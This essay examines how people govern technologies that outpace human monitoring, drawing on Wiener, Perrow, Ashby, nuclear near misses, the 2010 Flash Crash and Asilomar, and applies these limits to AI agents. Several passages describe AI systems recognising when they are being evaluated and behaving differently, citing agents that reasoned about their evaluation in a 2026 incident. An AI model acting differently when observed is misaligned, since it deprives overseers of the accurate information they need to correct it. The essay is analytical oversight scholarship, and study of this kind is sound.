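# Governing Technologies That Exceed Human Capacity to Monitor and Control Them

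## Why a technology beyond human monitoring is thought to be a distinct danger

Some technologies act faster, on a larger scale or in more complicated ways than the people responsible for them can follow. A trading program can place thousands of orders before anyone at the firm has read the first, and an AI system can write more code overnight than its users can review in a month. People usually keep a machine safe by watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. That safeguard weakens when they can no longer watch it properly, which is why a number of writers consider such technologies a different kind of danger from, say, a boiler that might burst. AI is now the main case, but the worry is older. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set it out clearly in 1960, and the same reasoning applies to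 nuclear weapons, automated markets and genetic engineering. The practical question is whether anyone can still govern such technologies, meaning set and enforce rules for how they operate.

### The control loop, control and oversight

To keep a machine in check, people must notice what it does, understand what that means, decide what to do about it, and intervene. These steps form a control loop, since each intervention changes what there is to notice next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist sees the mark, compares it with the image, concludes that the tool is wrong, and corrects the report.

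The loop resembles military strategist John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people who apply Boyd's cycle to automation tend to focus on deciding and acting, although Boyd put nearly all the complexity into "orient", the step of making sense of what one sees. The failures that critics of automation keep reporting (operators lose track of the situation, the context shifts, people misplace their trust) are mostly failures of that step.

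Control is the power to determine or change what a system does, directly and in time. Oversight is watching a system's operation to reduce its risks, with the ability to have it corrected or stopped. Manheim and Homewood distinguish the two by timing and level. In their account, control happens before or during operation and is part of engineering and day-to-day management, while oversight is either a review of what has already happened or the higher-level work of managers and policymakers. For example, using an alarm to flag odd behaviour is oversight, and shutting the system down in response is control. Oversight can therefore prevent harm only if someone has the control needed to act on what it finds.

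Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly. Under their working definition, one or more people deliberately monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it, to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. The radiologist's correction therefore counts as oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood would describe it as oversight that triggers control. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Both papers treat detection as a precondition, and Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and the causal influence to do so. They also judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone is not evidence of effective oversight.

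### Wiener's argument

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people cannot necessarily interfere with a machine at any time just because they made it. Over a limited range of operation, machines act much faster and more precisely than people, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. Wiener grants that people may be able to understand whatever a machine does "sooner or later", but that understanding may come long after the machine has finished, when even correct criticism can be useless. He gives the example of a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts to seeing it. He concludes that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance to ward off disaster.

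Wiener thought learning machines made this worse. The checkers programs of the day reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight they gave to various features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat their programmers, who knew the learning procedure but not the strategy it produced. Wiener thought such methods leave designers and operators without an effective grasp of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, while intervention might still help.

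Wiener then borrows a comparison from neurology. A paralysed patient cannot stand because he cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand either, because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener says that human action depends on feedback, so controlling a machine requires both a means of changing its course and the information that would prompt someone to use it. Operators who have an off switch but cannot tell when to press it are like the ataxic patient, and a better switch would not give them the information they lack.

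Speed is less essential to the danger than the car example suggests. Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is not fast, and Wiener says the trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is quicker. He concludes that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

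### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist who had built a checkers program that learned, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage but omits the words "Wiener to the contrary". The newsletter Pessimists Archive includes them, and they show that Samuel was flatly contradicting Wiener.

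Samuel's denial concerns two of Wiener's claims, that machines can show originality and that they might come to dominate their makers. His point about will has some weight against the second claim, but his own results weaken his case against the first. The abstract of his checkers paper reports that a computer can learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote its program, given only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of relevant factors with unspecified weights. Samuel "put in" the winning strategy only by putting in a method for finding it, and he did not know from the method what strategy it would find.

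Wiener's claim about timing holds whether or not machines can be original. A program with no will of its own can follow its author's instructions exactly, as the bottle factory does, and still do damage before the author notices the mistake in them.

Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described the later Wiener as almost paranoid about automation, judged his fears largely unjustified, and complained that his followers blamed the computer for man's failings. Two decades without a catastrophe are evidence against Wiener's forecasts, and Pessimists Archive extends the same complaint to the present. They are weaker evidence against his conditional claim about what happens when a machine acts faster than people can understand and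 nothing else restrains it. Samuel accepted Wiener's premise about speed, crediting the computer with a million-fold advantage over the brain. Some human failings were also part of Wiener's warning, which covered human errors that a machine carries out too quickly for anyone to catch.

### Anders's Promethean gap

Wiener's operators lack timely information. The German philosopher Günther Anders, writing after the Second World War and the atomic bomb, described a problem that more information might not fix. In *The Obsolescence of Man*, he used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or take responsibility for. An essay in the defence and security publication War on the Rocks applies the idea to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems.

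The gap matters to the control loop because people build monitors only for harms they have imagined. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that advanced AI may create "unknown unknown" risks, which casts doubt on the risk-management practice of listing risks in advance and assigning a safeguard to each. The other half of Anders's idea is about answering for what one has made. The War on the Rocks essay argues that people may remain formally responsible while the practical ability to understand and intervene becomes scattered across companies, operators, models and public authorities.

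Anders's diagnosis is hard to test. It does not specify how wide the gap is for a particular technology, or whether drills and simulations could narrow it. Wiener's version is more useful for governance because it involves quantities that people can estimate.

### The argument as premises

Neither Wiener nor Manheim and Homewood number their steps. Put together from their work, the modern argument comes out roughly as follows.

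1. Nobody can foresee and specify everything that a powerful technology will do, so some harmful behaviour appears only in use.
2. To limit such harm people rely on the control loop, which helps only if it finishes before the harm is done or while someone can still undo it.
3. Human perception, attention and understanding are limited, so every step of the loop takes time and some steps can fail outright.
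4. Some technologies exceed those limits, so that at least one step fails or comes too late.
5. For some of these technologies nothing else, such as built-in limits, automatic cut-outs or other machines, makes up for the missing step.
6. Some of the harm that they can do is severe and permanent.

Conclusion: whoever deploys such a technology accepts a chance of severe harm that no one will be able to correct in time.

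### Five ways to exceed human capacity

The fourth premise covers several different situations, and they call for different remedies.

The clearest source of danger is speed. Manheim and Homewood describe cases where harm happens faster than a person can understand and react. Slowing the system down, or making it wait for approval, would help in such cases.

Even when each action is slow enough to check, a system may take too many actions for overseers to check them all. The limit is then monitoring capacity, the share of a system's activity that overseers can examine well enough to catch what matters. Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision roughly as coverage times detection times remediation. If reviewers read 5% of a system's outputs, spot 80% of the faults in what they read, and fix every fault they spot, they deal with 4% of the faults (0.05 × 0.8 × 1). Reviewing the same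 outputs more carefully cannot raise that figure above 5%.

Opacity prevents effective oversight even when overseers have plenty of time and can see everything. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes the code of a complex software system. Engineers can test the result, but watching the changes being made accomplishes little, however many reviewers there are, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a given change will affect.

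A technology has irreversible reach when people detect a problem and respond, but the response makes no difference because the effects have spread too far or nobody can undo them. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer it discovers the next day, but nobody can reverse a missile strike.

The last of the five is behaviour that changes under observation, so what monitors see is a poor guide to the rest. In AI, this is usually evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. According to War on the Rocks, some of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 reasoned about the evaluation itself. Monitoring can mislead even when the system does not recognise that it is being observed. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing, where feedback can mask errors. Police patrol where the software predicts crime, record some there, and so appear to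 confirm the prediction.

### Harm and stopping time

A simple relation ties most of this together:

harm before a stop = rate of harm × stopping time

Stopping time is the total time needed to notice, understand, decide and intervene. It often starts with the detection lag, the time between a harmful action and someone responsible learning of it.

Wiener gives no figures for his car, so this example assumes a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a driver who brakes 1.5 seconds after the wall comes into view. In that time the car uses up 20 × 1.5 = 30 metres of road, which is the "harm" in this example. If the wall was 25 metres away when it came into view, the car hits it at full speed, however good its brakes are.

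The car also travels while braking. If it slows by 7 metres per second every second, it takes about 2.9 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 metres per second. This adds 29 metres, for a total of 59. At twice the initial speed, the car travels 60 metres while the driver reacts and about 114 while braking, so the total distance nearly triples.

The bottle factory, by contrast, shows how a modest rate and a long delay can do the damage that a high rate does in seconds. Assuming an output of 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day and a lag of 180 days, the owner ends up with 1.8 million of them. The relation also covers ataxia, in which the problem is never noticed, and paralysis, in which no one ever intervenes. In both cases the stopping time is infinite, and speeding up the remaining steps does not help.

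The relation assumes a steady rate of harm, so it underestimates the harm when a system can copy itself or recruit others. If the rate starts at one unit an hour and doubles every hour, a ten-hour delay produces about 1,476 units of harm, compared with 10 at a constant rate. The relation also does not apply to a single irreversible act, where all that matters is whether overseers can stop the system before the act occurs.

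### Why the danger is called distinct

Most hazards become less dangerous as people gain experience with them. When a boiler bursts, engineers work out why and give the next one a better valve. This works even when people understand little at first, provided they can see the failure, trace its cause and survive it.

A technology that exceeds human monitoring undermines those conditions. According to Manheim and Homewood, oversight after the fact gives managers a reason to reduce risk beforehand, keeps failures from recurring, and warns other firms. Each of these benefits depends on somebody detecting the failure. If the harm is large enough, even detecting it comes too late to help. Wiener considered machines that might learn to decide when to launch a nuclear war, and remarked that getting enough real experience to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn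 from war games instead, and a machine could win on points under the rules of the game at the cost of national survival.

The claim is that the same property produces the hazard and impairs the usual remedy for it. The danger may not be new, since theorists have found versions of it in older technologies. Some study "normal accidents", which arise from interactions that nobody foresaw in tightly linked systems. Others study the "containment problem", the difficulty of controlling a technology once it spreads.

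### What would have to be false

The conclusion needs all six premises, and critics can attack it at several places.

A technology that runs too fast for people to monitor is not necessarily dangerous, because designers can sometimes specify safe behaviour completely. Manheim and Homewood cite automatic fuel injection in a car engine, which is too fast for any human to supervise and which engineers manage by setting strict limits in advance. This approach requires a formal description of the system and of every situation in which the limits must hold. Manheim and Homewood think it fails where the context changes or the range of possible actions is open. General-purpose AI agents operate under these conditions.

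The argument also fails when the potential harm is small or reversible. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an AI-driven text adventure game, which arguably needs no oversight of its own. This exception covers many uses of AI, but not the ones that people worry about.

A more ambitious reply is that instruments can extend human capacity. A speedometer, for example, shows a driver his speed more accurately than his senses can. If such instruments, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, improve as quickly as the technology they monitor, then they meet Wiener's condition that understanding keep pace, and the fourth or fifth premise fails. This reply requires that people can trust the instruments, and if they cannot check them, the original difficulty returns.

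Finally, whoever deploys a technology can run it below its full abilities, because they choose how fast it acts, what it can access and whose approval it needs. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect people to keep making such choices. If they do, the danger the argument describes remains hypothetical. However, much of a fast machine's value comes from not having to wait for people, so each pause for a human decision makes it less useful.

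## How earlier technologies that were hard to control have been governed

People have lived for decades with nuclear weapons, electronic markets and engineered microbes, although nobody could monitor them completely or correct every mistake in time. None has yet caused the catastrophe its critics feared. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about how much of such records is due to good management and how much to luck. The answer bears on whether AI could be governed the same way.

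### Normal accidents and high reliability

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Every part of a system can fail, including the operators and the procedures, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that the designers didn't anticipate and the operators weren't trained for. Together they defeat the safeguards, confuse the operators and can bring down the whole system. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

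Interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to accidents, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between components, which set off sequences of events that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects others. Complexity makes it harder to notice and understand a fault, and coupling leaves less time for every step of the control loop. In a loosely coupled system, the same fault might do little damage while somebody worked out what had happened.

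Adding safeguards can cause accidents. In 1966, engineers had fitted the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan with a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature, and it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems in which parts can interact unexpectedly and failures spread quickly if an accident would be extremely serious.

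Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (backups and duplicate parts). Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or loosen the coupling. They don't have to predict every accident, either. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. This partly answers the worry that nobody can foresee everything a powerful technology will do, but it works only where a similar safeguard exists.

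The optimistic answer came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying "high-reliability organisations" in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. With colleagues, they examined aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management, where work looked dangerous but serious accidents seemed rare. They attributed this safety record to leaders who valued safety as much as performance, a culture of reliability that let front-line staff make decisions, constant learning from near misses, and considerable redundancy.

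Dulac and colleagues object that most of these systems are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to fix a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. The Berkeley researchers themselves reported that staff knew almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with waivers for unresolved potential problems on more than 3,000 of its just over 4,000 most critical components.

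The two schools disagree less than they seem to. Good management appears to work where designers have left some slack and staff understand the equipment, and neither condition holds in the systems that worried Perrow.

### Nuclear command and control

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The limits of safety*, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the military had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. It also had a difficult job. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that the weapons always had to work when ordered, even after a devastating surprise attack, and never go off otherwise. Keeping them ready to fire within minutes made the system tightly coupled.

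During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, leaders in Washington could not monitor what thousands of guards, pilots and radar operators were doing, or know how each would interpret an ambiguous signal. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. The alarm he set off rang at an air base in Wisconsin as a signal that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an official drove onto the runway to stop them. Days later, radar operators picked up a satellite just as someone loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet attack. They reported an incoming missile, and officials realized the mistake only after no explosion came.

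Afterwards the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The United States put coded locks on weapons, required two people for critical steps, and in 1968 stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers routinely in the air. These measures loosened the coupling, since one person's error or bad judgement was less likely to cause a disaster on its own. But Sagan found officers who had tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders, and an unstable pilot who deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's bombs.

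A good deal still depended on luck. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes how officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 considered firing a nuclear torpedo while American ships dropped depth charges. Vasili Arkhipov, one of three officers with a say in the decision, voted against firing.

The argument between optimists and pessimists depends on how one interprets these episodes. Something caught every error, which an optimist can cite as evidence that layers of protection work. But no one had planned for an official with a car, or Arkhipov's temperament, to serve as one of those layers. Sagan himself concluded that the organisations had done worse than people knew, but better than they should have expected. That seems fair. It supports the pessimists' account of how these failures happen, but doesn't show how likely any of the near misses was to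 end in war.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

Markets offer a cleaner example of tight coupling, because traders' computers react to each other's orders in fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Much of it began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official timeline, to which FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds the time when the selling program stopped:

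- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- 2:45:28: The E-mini has fallen 5.1%. Buy orders have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically halts trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs.
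- 2:51: The selling program finishes, having kept selling into the recovery.
- 3:08: The E-mini is nearly back where it started.

The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If panic raised the volume to 80,000, it would sell 7,200, even though high volume in a falling market does not mean there are more willing buyers. During the crash, volume was nearly eight times its earlier level.

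The stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 happened too fast for any person to follow. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, testified that the Dow Jones index lost a further 573 points in about five minutes. The official explanation came almost five months later, and people still dispute it. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price. Nearly five years after the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that included placing deceptive orders just before it.

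The halt worked anyway because it responded to a symptom, so nobody had to understand the cause first. It also cut the time needed to stop trading to what a machine could manage. *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' staff findings that a pause gives traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to reassess, so the pause probably helped mostly by interrupting the automatic selling and letting buy orders build up.

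However, it covered only one market. Individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, a remedy that few other technologies allow. In June the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. A 10% price swing within five minutes would stop trading in that stock across all US markets for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

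Luck also helped, because the crash came more than an hour before the closing bell and no bad news arrived to justify the lower prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if a major news event moved the market. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, and the newer rules did not protect investors adequately.

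### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators could add circuit breakers after the crash because the damage was modest and the exchanges could change their rules within weeks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that control is seldom this easy. Genus and Stirling quote his 1980 statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

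Many effects of a technology appear only once people deploy it widely, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out. Meanwhile, other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. For example, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s. By the time chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, they were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Governments did not agree to cut production until 1987, and they succeeded largely because industry could develop substitutes.

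Collingridge's remedy was to give up on forecasting and keep decisions easy to reverse, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling list related advice that later writers tend to neglect, such as keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when somebody has made a mistake, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For example, a country building twenty small power stations can change its plans after the third, which it could not do if it had spent the same money on one giant plant.

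Following this advice costs money, since large units are often cheaper to run and spare options are an expense that competitors may avoid. The advice also offers little help when the first serious mistake with a technology can't be undone, and the only reversible decision may then be not to build it yet.

### From Asilomar to mirror life

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Nobody knew, and nobody could have noticed an escape as it happened, because microbes are invisible to the naked eye and any illness might appear years later.

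Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA work. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, so riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and often weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience. This closely matched what Collingridge wanted, because the scientists acted early and the rules were easy to change.

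It is less clear that the rules prevented a disaster. Most of the organisms turned out to be far less dangerous than feared, so laboratories might have been safe with weaker precautions. The guidelines also bound only federally funded researchers, and the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop and mostly keep their word, but not that such an agreement would hold against a hazard as bad as the one they feared.

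Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium, a form of "mirror life", would reverse both. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread irreversibly. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe.

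One objection is that a mirror bacterium might not find enough food, since most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. The group replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could give the cell the means to digest others. No experiment with the finished organism could settle the question safely. But nobody can make one yet, the group thought that doing so was at least a decade away, and no industry depends on it. Stopping now would mean giving up little, so this is about as favourable a case for early restraint as Collingridge's dilemma allows.

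### Suleyman's containment problem

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and leads Microsoft AI, doubts that restraint usually works, though he has a commercial interest in the technology he warns about. Suleyman (2023), in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment, including the ability to stop it from spreading at all. The containment problem is that makers quickly lose control of how others use an invention, while the need for control grows with the invention's power.

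*The Coming Wave* argues that past attempts to contain technologies, such as the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing, largely failed. It lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world. The list is weaker evidence against containment than it seems, because it leaves out any technology that people successfully contained or never built. Efforts to contain nuclear weapons have not shut the technology down, but they have had considerable success in slowing it, as only nine states have the weapons after eighty years.

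Reviewers of Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* mostly criticise his remedies. In *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs call the wave metaphor simplistic and many of the proposals naive. Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety, but landing on the moon was a well-defined task, and they expect an international safety programme to be a "wicked problem", more like ending poverty. Brad Worley, reviewing the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, finds it alarmist and most of its ten steps unattainable. If he is right about the steps, that somewhat supports Suleyman's view that these technologies are very hard to contain.

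Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, accept the problem but object to relying on the nation-state, since no single state can contain something that almost anyone could use. They differ from Suleyman partly in emphasis, because he also proposes international agreements. His argument deserves some caution too, because he is an AI executive and the belief that technology spreads regardless is convenient for someone who builds it. He says explicitly, however, that this belief does not excuse technologists.

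### What carries over to AI

The cases differ in ways that affect which remedies could work for AI.

| Technology | Speed of harm | Number of actors | Physical bottleneck | Visibility of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Minutes to hours | Nine states | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Explosions obvious, near misses secret |
| Automated markets | Seconds to minutes | Thousands of firms | Trades pass through exchanges | High, because prices are public |
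| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Days to years | Some specialist laboratories | Skills and equipment | Low at first |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably weeks to years | None yet, a few laboratories could try | Nobody can yet build the cell | Low at first |
| AI agents | Seconds to months | Few leading developers, very many users | Chips and data centres for training, little for copying | Often low |

AI agents, like automated markets, act quickly, so circuit breakers are an obvious safeguard to borrow. But a circuit breaker needs a reliable sign of trouble and a safe state to fall back on. Markets have both, since everyone can see the price and a five-second pause harms hardly anyone. An agent doing the wrong task may give no sign as clear as a 10% fall in price, and halting it may do harm if it is halfway through changing a hospital's records. Loosening the coupling carries over better to agents,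 for example by limiting what an agent may access or change without approval.

The nuclear comparison holds best for training. The most capable models require large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count more easily than they can count programmers, so international verification could use those counts. The comparison is much weaker for a finished model, which is a file that can be copied. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption through export controls, and largely failed because code is easy to copy.

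Asilomar relied on a small professional community that shared funders and had no large commercial stake in continuing the research. AI developers have already paused some training, but they compete for customers, and many businesses now depend on their products. If Collingridge is right, the period when AI is easiest to control may be ending. AI also poses a difficulty that none of the older cases had, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

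All these comparisons suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. Eighty years without such a war therefore only about doubles the odds that the annual risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. And if the war would have left no historians, any historian would find a record without one, whatever the risk had been.

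Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to report them. They are still hard to turn into probabilities, since nobody knows how often a false alarm like the one in 1962 would lead to a launch. Public records of them are also incomplete. Sagan had to search formerly classified archives for his examples, and some of the bomber crashes he found were missing from the official histories.

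## Whether theory sets limits on control

The historical record can't show how much of past safety was luck, so some researchers have turned to mathematics to ask whether certain systems are impossible to control however well people manage them. Results in cybernetics limit what a controller with few responses can achieve, and results in computer science limit what anyone can predict about a program. Most of the proofs are sound, but people often quote their conclusions without the assumptions.

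### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated control as a game. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) sets out a table with a row for each possible disturbance and a column for each possible response. The regulator, whoever or whatever is trying to keep things in order, sees the disturbance and picks a response, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

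His law of requisite variety then follows from counting. Variety is the number of possibilities, usually measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number):

outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − regulator variety

Suppose there are 1,024 disturbances (10 bits) and the regulator has 16 responses (4 bits). Each outcome can appear only once in each column, so it can cover at most 16 of the 1,024 rows. There must therefore be at least 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 different outcomes, or 10 − 4 = 6 bits. To force a single outcome, the regulator would need at least 1,024 responses. These limits follow from counting entries in the table, so no regulator design can avoid them.

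Sixty-four is also the best case, since the regulator may have the wrong 16 responses or fail to use them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards Ashby's law. An operator who has a stop button but never dares to press it adds no variety. A regulator can also respond too late, as when a heater powerful enough for a blizzard reacts too slowly to keep a room warm.

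However, 64 outcomes need not be a problem. One solution is to face fewer disturbances. The 1,024 disturbances might be the combinations of ten components with two possible states each. If six of the components always copy the other four, only 16 combinations occur, and 16 responses might be enough. Ashby thought that finding a constraint like this was the only hope for a regulator that could neither gain capacity nor lower its standards. Designers can also remove disturbances, for example by limiting an AI agent's permissions.

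The other solution is to accept any outcome within a broad safe set. If all 64 outcomes are room temperatures between 19°C and 25°C, the regulator has succeeded even though the temperature varies. Ashby called lowering one's standards a "somewhat trivial" solution, but many safety goals are broad to begin with. A hospital can accept variation in how an AI tool words its reports, as long as the tool avoids harmful errors.

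Ashby's assumption that no outcome repeats within a column can also fail. An off switch is one response that produces the same outcome, a stopped machine, for very different disturbances. The five-second trading halt in 2010 was a similar response. Ashby allows for such cases by letting each outcome appear up to *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum by log *k*. With *k* = 4, an outcome could cover 16 × 4 = 64 rows, and the minimum falls to 16 outcomes (10 − 4 − 2 = 4 bits).

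People who apply the law to AI often omit these escapes. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, argues that agents' variety grows with their number, tools and autonomy while human variety stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". This argument assumes a popular version of the law, in which the regulator needs as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this version doesn't hold in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet it usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

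*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the more careful argument that a single audit is the wrong kind of check for a fleet of agents that keeps generating new behaviour, and describes this as an application of Ashby's law, "not an information-theoretic proof". The law doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion without a count of the disturbances and outcomes that matter.

The law also does not measure the effort needed to get information. An overseer with an off switch may need only one bit, whether the system is dangerous or safe, but getting that bit could take months of reading code.

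### The good regulator theorem

*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves something much narrower than it appears to. It does not establish that people can control only what they can model, a claim that would put any system too complex for them to model beyond their control.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy (roughly, the average uncertainty about the outcome). They show that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose a regulator chooses at random between two responses to some state. If the responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If they lead to the same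 outcome, the regulator isn't the simplest, because it could drop one response without changing the outcome. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns one response to each state, a model.

Most people mean more than that by "model". If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response satisfies the theorem, although it contains no information about the system's state. Entropy is also an odd measure of success. A heater that always brings a room to exactly 60°C makes the outcome perfectly predictable, but the room is too hot to live in. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

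Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original theorem doesn't prove the claim in its title, and offer a replacement. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment and updating them consistently. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This explains how simple artificial creatures can perform tasks with no apparent model inside them.

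*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a forum post, says the 1970 paper on the theorem has more than 1,700 citations and makes misleading claims. The theorem isn't evidence that controlling a system requires understanding it, though that may still be true in many cases.

### The halting problem and harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no procedure can answer every case correctly.

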